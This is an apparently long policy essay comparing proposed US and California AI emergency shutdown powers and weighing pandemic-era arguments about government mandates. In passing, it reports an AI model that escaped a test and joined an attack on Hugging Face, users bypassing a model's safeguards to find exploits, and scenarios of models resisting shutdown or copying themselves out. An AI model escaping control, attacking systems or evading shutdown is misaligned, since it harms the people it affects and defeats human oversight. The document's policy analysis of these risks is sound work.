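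The recommendations also include a power to cap *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Unlike a shutdown order, which would respond to a particular dangerous model, a cap could slow a whole line of research before any model had caused trouble.

On 7 December state legislators introduced a package of bills. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports that it would set safety standards, strengthen human oversight, ensure emergency shutdown plans for unsafe AI and impose a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. A moratorium goes further than what Newsom's experts had recommended three weeks earlier, which was the power to set a cap. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor will decide whether to sign any of the bills.

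### The SAFE AI and MONITOR Acts

The most recent federal proposals came after the midterm elections. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. Jacobs promised "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" in the announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). The outline would let states adopt stronger protections.

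The three released draft text on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service, and are still asking for comments. Transformer reports that the draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. The draft would also let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow. Most of these measures would not start for 18 months, so they would do little in an emergency in 2027.

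Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would require a company to get the government's approval before releasing an advanced model, whereas an emergency power lets a company go ahead until an official finds a reason to stop it. Prior approval avoids the problem of defining an emergency, but a slow or understaffed regulator could hold back useful models by failing to act, as the FDA held back laboratories' coronavirus tests in February 2020.

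### The proposals compared

The table compares the four proposals for emergency orders. The columns for California and the SAFE AI Act are based on their sponsors' November announcements, which are much less detailed than a bill.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act (July version) | California recommendations | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A "covered incident" has occurred | "Imminent catastrophic risk"; no probability or time frame | "An emergency"; not defined | "Serious and immediate danger"; not defined |
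| Who decides | Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting two other officials | Secretary of Commerce | "The state"; no official named | Not stated |
| Duration | No limit | 45 days (provisional) or 90 days (final) | Not stated | Not stated |
| Renewal | Not needed | On a fresh finding | Not stated | Not stated |
| Court review | Federal appeals court, if the company files within 60 days | Federal district court, then appeals court | Not stated | "Due process" promised; no details |
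| Evidence required | A determination; no standard of proof | Written finding for a final order; Secretary must justify the order at a hearing | Not stated | Not stated |

Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* argues that the November proposals assume someone can recognise an imminent catastrophe and act on it. The site, which covers AI risk management, wants legislators to establish what evidence would justify a shutdown, who may order one, and whether anyone has tested the procedure. California's plan to have outsiders check the shutdown switch regularly would address the testing, but its announcement does not specify what evidence would justify a shutdown.

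Of the two House bills, Lieu and Moran's allows an order only after an actual event, but the order can run indefinitely. Obernolte's bill limits each order to 90 days but lets officials act on a prediction. Congress could combine the event-based trigger with the expiry dates, which would meet more of the objections that courts and reformers raised to pandemic orders than either bill does alone. However, officials might then be unable to act on strong evidence of a danger that had not yet caused an incident.

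Neither bill does much to address the harm a shutdown could cause. Companies, hospitals and public services may depend on a model the government switches off. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, Homeland Security would have to consider disruption to critical infrastructure when writing the general rules, but its report to Congress on a particular order would have to cover only the incident, the order and the company, not the effects on users. The FRONTIER Act would require independent evaluators to weigh a model's benefits against its risks, but the trigger for an emergency order is based only on the risks. Ministers who closed schools in March 2020 received advice with the same gap, because nobody was responsible for estimating what pupils would lose.

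### Stopping models without a shutdown law

The federal government has already interrupted access to AI models without any of these powers. In June, the Commerce Department put export controls on two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Roll Call reports that, according to Anthropic, the government had learned that Amazon researchers could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and get it to find security flaws and show how to exploit them. The controls barred only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month.

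OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 publicly, but at the government's request it began with a small group of partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" when he announced it. On 8 July Axios reported that the Trump administration had cleared a broad launch. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, believes this formalised a practice of government approval for public releases. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that one of the GPT-5.6 models had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face, an accident in one of the company's own tests that control over releases had not prevented.

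The government next reportedly intervened in AI companies' research. OpenAI and Anthropic had each used unreleased models to find mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In early December, The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects government communications and intercepts foreign ones, had asked both companies to pause this research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies said they had restricted access to the findings, but they did not announce a pause.

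A request of this kind has no trigger, time limit or right of appeal, because the company is formally free to refuse. But a company that needs the government's goodwill may find it hard to refuse, and it has little to challenge in court because there is no order for a judge to review.

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, declared AI a national emergency in remarks prepared for the Senate floor on 2 December, citing warnings of human extinction (Curi, 2026, *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency*). Only the president can declare a national emergency under the National Emergencies Act, so Sanders's declaration had no legal force and gave no official new power over any company. He plans to reintroduce a bill next year that would pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

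The House bills would have treated these episodes differently. In the June episode, according to Anthropic, people defeated a safeguard, and the model did not conceal anything or resist shutdown. Homeland Security would therefore probably have had no covered incident to justify an order under the AI Kill Switch Act. Commerce could have acted under the FRONTIER Act if it found that the bypass created a material risk of a billion-dollar cyberattack. Its first order would have expired after 45 days, which is longer than the actual controls lasted. The AI Kill Switch Act also would not cover the cryptography research, because the companies did it intentionally. The FRONTIER Act would at least let Commerce consider restricting the models' internal use.

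### Frazier's objection

In *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Kevin Frazier (2026) warns that growing fear of catastrophic or existential risk from AI could make it normal for state and federal officials to invoke emergency powers before any emergency has occurred.

The proposals' wording gives this worry some basis. If a risk counts as imminent merely because it is present, a Secretary could find an imminent risk whenever respected experts were frightened enough, and could renew the finding every 90 days while they stayed frightened. Many AI researchers have been saying for years that they see a substantial chance of catastrophe, so a law that treated such opinions as a trigger would create something close to a permanent emergency. The United States already has dozens of national emergencies in force, which makes the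 concern about habit plausible.

Frazier's warning, however, is about officials *invoking* emergency powers too early, not about a legislature *enacting* them early. Lieu's case for his bill depends on that difference. In his announcement of the bill, quoted by Roll Call, he said that the federal government must have "clear authority and process to shut down rogue AI models". Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) describes a bill that would create that authority and require companies to report incidents. Legislators who write a power before a crisis have time to decide what should trigger it and when it should end. Without such a power in June, the government used an export rule that was aimed at foreigners but also took two products away from Americans.

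Writing an emergency power in advance narrows officials' authority only if the new power replaces the improvised ones. The AI Kill Switch Act would leave export controls and private requests as they are, so an official who could not meet its trigger could use them instead. British ministers did something similar in 2020 when they chose a public health act that was easier to use over a strict emergency law. The July version of the FRONTIER Act addresses this problem by making its orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. That clause is probably the best answer to Frazier in any of the proposals. But an official could still avoid it by giving a different reason, such as keeping technology from a foreign rival, and it would not stop an agency from making a private request.

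### Preparing without new powers

Governments can also prepare for an AI emergency without giving anyone the power to order a shutdown. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) makes this case, drawing on counterterrorism, cybersecurity and pandemic planning, where experts prepare for threats without knowing what form they will take or when they will come. It examines three scenarios: an AI system escapes human control, a foreign power steals a powerful model, and users bypass a public model's safeguards to develop a biological weapon. For each, it assesses whether the US government could detect, prevent and respond to the threat, and where the government would fall short.

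Emergency planners often deal with this uncertainty through *capability-based planning*. They list the tasks that many disasters would require and check whether somebody can do each one, rather than writing a separate plan for every possible disaster. For AI, the list might include learning of an incident within hours, reaching the engineers who can stop a model, keeping a hospital running when its software becomes unavailable, and telling the public what happened. An exercise can test all of these before anyone agrees on how likely extinction is, and even a planner who thinks that risk is tiny would want a hospital to keep running through an ordinary outage.

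Some of the 2026 proposals already contain measures of this sort. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, co-led in the House by California Democrat George Whitesides, would direct a federal centre to track how far AI systems can research and develop their own successors. The government could use the findings to judge whether stronger measures are necessary.

Congress could likewise pass the part of the AI Kill Switch Act that requires companies to build and maintain a shutdown capability, without the part that lets Homeland Security use it. That would still be a mandate, but a much smaller one than an order to shut down. Supporters quoted by the Office of Rep. Lieu point out that no law now ensures the biggest developers can shut their systems down. One of them, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, argues that developers with reliable controls would release products faster because customers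 would trust them, much as good brakes let a car go fast. If he is right, companies have a commercial reason to build the controls even without a mandate, though a company racing its competitors may put off a precaution that would also benefit them.

Brian Tse, who runs the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, wrote in Time in 2025 that China's national emergency response plan now lists AI safety alongside pandemics and cyberattacks. This can prompt ministries to assign responsibilities and hold exercises, but it does not prove that they have. China is also a poor example of using preparedness instead of coercion, because its government can already order a company to stop with few of the limits that American courts would impose.

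Preparation by itself works only if companies cooperate. OpenAI did in 2026, when it disclosed its own models' role in the Hugging Face attack and delayed a launch at the government's request. That is somewhat encouraging, but OpenAI had strong reasons to cooperate, and a company close to bankruptcy or far ahead of its rivals might not. If the last step in the government's plan is to call the company, the government has no next step if the company refuses.

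A shutdown order works best on a model that runs on computers its developer controls, because the developer can cut off every user at once. If a company has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone may have a copy, and the company cannot recall them. The same is true of a model that a thief has copied or that has copied itself elsewhere. In those cases, officials would need some of the measures in a voluntary plan, such as early detection, secure networks and backup systems, even if Congress gave them shutdown powers.

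## Does the pandemic record support scepticism about AI mandates?

Writers have been comparing AI with COVID-19 since 2020. Most of them think governments handled the pandemic badly, but they draw opposite conclusions about how much power governments should have over AI.

### The sceptics

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, makes a mild version of the sceptical case in the Mercatus Center's *AI Experts Aren’t Always Right About AI*. He thinks public health experts lost trust for good reason, because they often had the dominant voice while the United States botched testing, kept schools closed too long, vaccinated people too slowly and did unnecessary economic damage. In their defence, he says they are trained to put safety first, and he quotes Anthony Fauci's remark "I'm not an economist". Cowen argues that knowing how a virus or an AI model works does not make someone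 good at weighing safety against everything else, so he would have social and political scientists design the checks and balances for AI.

His argument is about who should design the rules and is compatible with strict ones. Two of his four complaints, about tests and vaccines, are that the government did too little.

In *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, the American writer Michael Lind (2026) opposes a comprehensive new AI law. His main reason is that AI is a tool with separate uses in medicine, commerce, communications and national security, so there is no "one" AI to regulate. He would rely chiefly on existing law, modified where necessary, and notes that President Trump and Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, both took similar positions in September. Khan wrote that law enforcers can already charge companies and their chief executives for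 releasing dangerous or defective products. Lind also distrusts self-regulation, because most of the successes its defenders cite come from industries that can do the public little harm.

That is a good reason to let medical regulators handle medical AI. The argument is weaker for a general-purpose model that breaks out of a test, as OpenAI's did in July, before anyone has put it to a use that a regulator covers. Prosecutors also usually act after the harm. But Lind's point does count against shutdown orders in one respect, because hospitals, banks and armies may all use the same model, and an order to stop it would affect all of them.

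Roger Bate, in *How a Techno-Optimist Became a Grave Skeptic*, makes the fullest case for scepticism. He wrote it for the Brownstone Institute, which has campaigned against pandemic restrictions. Before COVID-19, he expected AI to follow the path of railways and electricity, which people feared at first and then got used to. He says the pandemic changed his mind about institutions, not technology. He argues that governments chose drastic measures based on worst-case models, treated dissent as a moral failing and rarely admitted mistakes.

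Bate thinks governments also learn less from their mistakes than companies do. Liability, competition and reputation correct some of a company's errors. A government that acts to prevent a hypothetical catastrophe can call its failures necessary and keep the evidence secret. Bate does not deny that AI is dangerous, but these doubts about governments lead him to what he calls the oversight paradox. If someone must restrain advanced AI, only governments and international bodies have the power to do it, and he trusts them least to use that power with restraint and then give it up.

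In The Patriot Post's *AI Panic and COVID* (2026), the conservative campaigner Gary Bauer makes a partisan argument for scepticism. He claims that Democrats used the virus as an excuse to shut down the economy and change election laws before the 2020 election, and he suspects them of using fear of AI in the same way before the 2026 midterms. The facts fit this poorly. Republican governors in Ohio, Florida and Georgia issued stay-at-home orders in 2020, and Republicans helped to write both House shutdown bills. If the alarm had been an election tactic, it should have faded after the vote, but members of Congress published two more proposals within a month. Bauer's argument about competition with China does not depend on any of this and is much stronger.

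### Writers who draw a different lesson

In the first months of the pandemic, Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, worried that governments would do too little about AI. *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (Krakovna, 2020) discusses a future in which AI transforms the world gradually. By the definition she uses, the world economy would double over four years before it first doubled within a single year. Optimists hope that gradual change would let people learn from weaker systems, act on warning signs and agree in time that there is a problem.

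Krakovna argues that the pandemic gave institutions three opportunities, to learn from experience, to act on warnings and to agree on the danger, and that most institutions wasted them. Governments had experience of SARS but did not adapt its lessons to a virus that people can spread without symptoms. Western countries had at least a month's warning from China, yet most did not stock up on protective equipment or build testing capacity, though doing so would have been cheap. Agreement on the danger came so late that anyone who acted in time risked looking hysterical. She expects the same with AI, where people who dismiss the risk are seen as prudent sceptics.

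She later added evidence for and against her view. Britain put off locking down against the Alpha variant because ministers did not want to "cancel Christmas", and some countries banned travel to keep out Omicron when it was already spreading at home. But she thought governments had generally reacted faster to Omicron than to the original virus, which suggests that they improve with practice on similar threats. She also complained that nobody had responded to the possibility of a laboratory origin by restricting gain-of-function research. The United States did respond in this way years later, with its funding ban of 2026.

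Some people expect a limited AI disaster, often called a *warning shot*, to shock governments into acting well. *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed* (lc, 2022), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, predicts heavy restrictions if an AI laboratory causes a major disaster. It argues that the public blames officials far more for a reactor accident than for a natural epidemic, and would treat an AI accident like a reactor accident. Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that nobody knows what would happen, and that a warning shot might even speed up AI development. He was more confident that it would not suddenly turn a civilisation that was "massively failing" at the problem into one that handled it reasonably. lc agreed with that last point.

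Their exchange separates the prediction that governments would restrict AI from the prediction that they would do it well. The attack on Hugging Face was a small test of both. House members introduced two bills within days, but Congress has passed neither, and one might not have applied to the attack.

Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) suggests that rapid progress towards global rules may become politically possible only in a crisis, when the consequences of inaction are too great to ignore. If so, governments will adopt those rules in the conditions that Lind and Bate fear. Even people who hope the rules are never used therefore have a reason to draft them beforehand.

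Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that AI calls for emergency measures. Their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute describes AI as "normal technology", comparable to electricity or the internet. They argue that new methods take decades to change an economy, because people have to build products and reorganise their work around them. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Safety concerns slow adoption further in risky fields such as medicine, where one tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

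Narayanan and Kapoor think most harm comes from deploying AI, not from developing it, so they expect there will be time to respond. They want governments to reduce uncertainty about AI and to build resilience, the ability to absorb harm and recover from it. After the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators did something like this by adopting circuit breakers that interrupt trading. They argue that drastic measures designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

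The sceptics' belief that there will be time to respond to AI's risks looks less secure than it did in 2025. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during a test, so the slow spread of AI through the economy gave no protection against this attack. The case for resilience still holds, because backup systems and secure networks are useful whether AI advances slowly or quickly.

### Testing the sceptical argument

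Put together, the sceptics' case has five premises:

1. Experts overstated the danger of the virus.
2. Mandates added little to what people did voluntarily.
3. Officials ignored the costs.
4. Emergency powers outlasted the emergency.
5. Governments would repeat these mistakes with AI.

In the spring of 2020 most experts predicted too few deaths rather than too many, and AI forecasters have mostly predicted too little progress. In *Yes, you should panic about AI*, the Dutch historian Rutger Bregman (2026) goes further, arguing that the people who warned about AI have been right for ten years, while those who called it hype have repeatedly been wrong. He has a point about how fast AI has improved, but we can't tell from that record how dangerous the models are.

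The claim that mandates added little holds fairly well for American stay-at-home orders and for mask laws, but poorly for vaccine certificates in France and Italy. Whether it carries over to AI depends on why people acted without being forced. Many stayed at home because they were afraid of catching the virus themselves. A company that trains a dangerous model earns the revenue while strangers bear most of the risk, and if it holds back, its rivals may overtake it. Companies therefore have weaker reasons for voluntary restraint than people had during the pandemic, so a mandate could add more.

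Bate would answer that liability and reputation restrain companies, and they do for ordinary harms. But a company cannot pay damages many times larger than its assets, so liability is weakest for the large disasters that the shutdown bills address.

The sceptics' best-supported premise is that officials ignored the harm their measures caused. School closures are the clearest British and American example. In *Lessons From a Pandemic*, Amba Kak describes a starker one in India, which locked down in March 2020 with barely four hours' notice. When the government was later asked how many migrant workers had died travelling home, it said no such data was available. Kak, who studies AI policy, argues more broadly that whoever collects the data decides which harms count.

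Kak is as worried about governments that use AI as about governments that restrict people. In 2013 Michigan introduced an automated system to detect fraud in unemployment claims and laid off about a third of the unemployment agency's staff. After hundreds of people complained of unfair fines, the state's auditor found that the system had been wrong 92 per cent of the time. Kak wants governments to assess the impact of such systems before adopting them and to consult the people affected. A legislature that takes neglected harms seriously would have to apply the same test to permitting AI as to stopping it.

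A safety rule can also do harm by pushing people towards something worse. Frazier (2026), in *Beware of panic policies*, recalls a proposal by American paediatricians in 2001 to require a separate aeroplane seat for every infant. Some parents would have driven to avoid the extra fare, and driving is much more dangerous than flying. Another group of paediatricians estimated that, even if nobody switched to driving and the seat cost only $20 per round trip, the rule would cost about $4.3 million for each year of life saved. The aviation regulator rejected the idea. Frazier sees the same mistake in state proposals to ban AI tools after several young Americans came to harm, since many children cannot get an appointment with a psychiatrist. The example supports a duty to estimate what users would do without a model before ordering it stopped, but it does not show that stopping a model would always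 do more harm than good.

Most governments gave up their pandemic emergency powers, though some kept them after the emergency ended, so Bate overstates the pattern when he writes that such powers "are rarely surrendered willingly". His case is stronger for AI. An epidemic wave ends, and the public can see cases fall, but AI models keep getting more capable. A power justified by their capabilities therefore has no natural end, and legislators would have to write one into the law.

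The prediction that governments would repeat their mistakes is ambiguous, because Bate fears excess and Krakovna fears delay. The same agency could make both kinds of mistake, as the FDA did when it was first too strict and then too lax with coronavirus tests. This record supports powers that someone outside the agency can check and correct quickly. Simply weakening the powers would reduce one kind of error and increase the other.

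### Who has to prove their case

Sceptics can accept that the evidence is mixed and still object to a mandate, if the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to coerce people. In the first months of the pandemic, the American philosophers Winsberg, Brennan and Surprenant (2020) made this argument about lockdowns in *How Government Leaders Violated Their Epistemic Duties during the SARS-CoV-2 Crisis*. They claim that governments relied on data and models too poor to justify such severe restrictions, and they compare a lockdown to imprisonment, which a state may not impose without good evidence of guilt. They do not claim that milder policies would have been better.

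In a summary on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians (2020), the three respond to the objection that refusing to lock down was also dangerous, just as releasing a guilty suspect is. They accept that someone who only adds up good and bad outcomes would have found staying open as hard to justify as closing. But they say that liberals treat freedom as the default, and that "the greater the imposition, the stronger the justification needed".

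The philosophers Van Basshuysen and White (2021) found in *Were Lockdowns Justified?* that Imperial College's Report 9 had not exaggerated in the way Winsberg and his co-authors claimed. The critics had cited an early WHO fatality rate of 3.4 per cent, but that was a share of reported cases, whereas Report 9 used 0.9 per cent of all infections. In the scenario closest to what Britain did, the report projected a peak of 4,000 patients in intensive care. England alone had about 3,900 in April 2020, under stricter restrictions than those modelled, so the projection was, if anything, too low.

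The critics also cited a forecast of more than 15,000 deaths in Sweden by the end of April as evidence against Report 9. Van Basshuysen and White point out that another team produced that forecast with a different model.

Winsberg, Brennan and Surprenant replied in *This Paper Attacks a Strawman but the Strawman Wins* (2021) that van Basshuysen and White had misread their claims and that the criticisms failed anyway. Van Basshuysen and White answered in *The Epistemic Duties of Philosophers* (2021) that they had never tried to prove lockdowns justified and had argued only that this particular case against lockdowns rested on false statements. They agreed that the costs had been devastating.

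White, van Basshuysen and Frisch (2021) dispute the principle in *When is Lockdown Justified?* They argue that a government may restrict liberty on uncertain evidence if people's ordinary behaviour puts others at unacceptable risk and there is no time to wait for better evidence.

The condition about risk needs a limit, because driving endangers others too and nobody wants to ban it. White and her co-authors take one from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who holds that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable only as part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Drivers endanger one another, but all of them get to drive. An elderly person who has to isolate to avoid the virus gains little from everyone else's freedom to mix. White and her co-authors also use one of Brennan's own examples against his side. He had argued elsewhere that a state may quarantine travellers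 who return from an unexplored planet and refuse precautions, even though nobody knows whether they carry a disease.

Urgency lowers the standard of evidence because waiting can remove the chance to act. In March 2020 a delay of two weeks could have done irreversible damage, whereas ministers could lift a lockdown that proved too harmful. White and colleagues limit this defence to the first decision, in rich countries that could soften the lockdown's effects. Afterwards a government must keep gathering evidence and look for less burdensome measures. They adapt the comparison with prison to reflect this, noting that the police may hold a suspect for 24 hours, but not for months, on evidence too weak to convict.

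In *Freedom and viruses*, Oberman (2022) questions whether a presumption in favour of freedom counts against lockdowns at all. A virus also restricts what people can do, so protecting them from it can protect their freedom. A government still bears the burden of proof, but it can cite freedom as well as health in trying to meet it.

The principle that Winsberg and his co-authors defend requires less evidence for AI mandates than for lockdowns. Ordering one company to stop running one model restricts people much less than confining a whole population, although the model's users lose something too. Hansson's test also favours some regulation. Many people benefit from AI, but someone who gains little from it and had no say in its development still bears the risk of a catastrophe.

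Urgency is harder to show, because a general belief that AI may one day be catastrophic does not prove that waiting three months for better evidence would make it too late to act. A model that was copying itself onto outside computers would come much closer to proving it. The reasoning of White and her co-authors therefore supports a short order after a specific event, but gives little support to renewing that order for years on the same evidence.

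### How likely a disaster has to be

Simple arithmetic can show how the pandemic record bears on the decision. Suppose a measure costs *C* and removes a share *e* of the risk of a disaster that would cause a loss of *L*. If the probability of disaster without the measure is *p*, the expected benefit is *p* × *e* × *L*. The measure is worth taking when this benefit exceeds *C*, or when *p* is greater than *C*/(*e* × *L*).

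| Cost (*C*) | Share of risk removed (*e*) | Loss (*L*) | Acting pays if the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 1,000 | 2% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 10% |
| 30 | 0.5 | 1,000 | 6% |
| 30 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 30% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 100,000 | 0.02% |

The numbers are invented, but they show which estimates the sceptics' evidence can change. Learning losses give us reason to expect a mandate to do more harm than officials first admit, and the small effect of mask laws gives us reason to expect it to remove less risk. Someone who thinks a disaster has a 5 per cent chance should support the measure in the top row and oppose it in the next three, so evidence from the pandemic alone could persuade that person to oppose a mandate. But that evidence doesn't show whether the chance of an AI disaster is 5 per cent or 0.05 per cent.

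The bottom row shows a danger in this reasoning. If the loss is large enough, almost any probability seems to justify almost any measure, and human extinction is about the largest loss possible. Sceptics are right to distrust an argument that could never give an official a reason to stop. The answer is to demand evidence for *e*. A measure that does nothing to prevent the disaster fails however large the loss, and one that makes the disaster more likely has a negative *e*, so no probability could justify it.

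The probability must also cover the same period as the measure. A 10 per cent chance of catastrophe over 75 years, spread evenly, is about 0.03 per cent in any 90 days. A survey of worried researchers therefore does little to justify a 90-day shutdown order, unless the order would also reduce the danger after it expires. Evidence that a particular model is dangerous now could greatly raise the probability for those 90 days.

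Finally, the formula compares acting now only with never acting. If a few weeks of testing would reveal whether a model is dangerous, and the model can do no harm in the meantime, waiting is better even when the probability is above the threshold. But waiting may lose everything the measure could have saved if the chance to act would be gone by then.

### Where AI differs from a virus

Pandemic rules bound nearly everyone, and the police had to enforce them in parks and homes. An AI shutdown order would bind a few companies that the government can easily find, so it would be easier to enforce and less of a threat to personal liberty. But companies can resist more effectively than households, because they have lawyers, lobbyists and information that the regulator lacks.

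In the pandemic, the harm from the virus was easier to see than the harm from closing schools. If a regulator ordered an AI system shut down, the harm from the shutdown would probably be easier to see than the harm it prevented. Customers would complain within minutes, but nobody could count the disasters avoided. The regulator might therefore face more pressure to lift the order too early than to keep it too long, the reverse of what Bate expects. His fear is more plausible for rules on future products, because customers would not miss a model that was never built.

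Bate and Krakovna disagree most deeply about which mistakes people can undo. Bate thinks the controls may be harder to escape than the technology. He is probably wrong about a single order, because a company can preserve a model and restart it later, but nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. He may be right about a permanent system of controls over computing power and research, because it would create agencies and companies with an interest in keeping it.

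Foreign competition has no close equivalent in the pandemic. New Zealand could protect its people by closing its border while the virus spread elsewhere, but the United States could not keep out the effects of a dangerous model built in China. Bauer reports expert estimates that China is six to nine months behind, and argues that Beijing would benefit if America suddenly stopped. On those figures, a 90-day halt to all of a leading company's development would use up between a third and a half of its lead. If a less careful developer then took the lead, the halt could increase the danger.

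This objection applies strongly to a long national pause but only weakly to an order to stop one model that has escaped its developer's control, because such a model is of little use to the country that built it. Bauer asks readers to imagine American scientists refusing to build the atomic bomb while Nazi Germany worked on its own, but the example is flawed because Germany was never close to having one. The Manhattan Project continued even after American intelligence learned this in late 1944, which suggests that fear of a rival, like an emergency declaration, can outlast the evidence for it.

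Most of the scientists who advised the British government on COVID-19 worked for universities or public bodies and had nothing to sell, whereas many of the people who know most about frontier AI work for the companies that build it, and often own shares in them. Cowen's worry about experts who see only one side of a trade-off takes a different form for AI, because company staff may have financial reasons to play down or exaggerate a danger.

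### Interests on both sides

The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, argues that the AI industry has imposed the story that AI could destroy humanity. Large AI companies have a plausible motive, because calling a product powerful enough to end the world also advertises it, and strict rules can be easier for them to meet than for small competitors.

Tyler Johnston's *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026) finds industry money behind attacks on people who warn about AI. Johnston has a position in the dispute himself, as the founder of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies. He used AI tools to collect more than 10,000 Twitter posts and sort the attacks into nine types, such as calling effective altruism a doomer cult or saying that existing liability law is enough. Each type became much more common straight after Jacob Coxon resigned from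 Anthropic in September. Many of the busiest accounts had ties to the White House, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz or political groups that the industry supports.

Johnston searched for people promoting these attacks, so his sample cannot show how many sceptics in general have such ties. Some of the accounts he found had no known link to the industry, and a burst of similar posts can follow a famous resignation without coordination. He also acknowledges that well-funded groups are working hard to spread the warnings and deserve scepticism too.

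Ball and Johnston can both be right, because the industry is divided. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed that ways to pace AI development are needed, while investors in other AI companies pay for campaigns against regulation. Each side can therefore find a financial motive behind the other's argument. Such a motive is a reason to check a claim but not to reject it, so Lind's case for existing law would be no weaker if Andreessen Horowitz agreed with it.

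Motives matter more when outsiders cannot check what a company says. If a company reports that its new model is too dangerous for competitors to copy, or that a rival's model needs no restrictions, an official without independent evidence can only guess how far the company's interests shaped the report. British ministers in March 2020 could at least compare estimates from several universities that did not profit from the answer. To do the same for AI, a government would need testers who do not depend on the companies for income and who can examine models before release.
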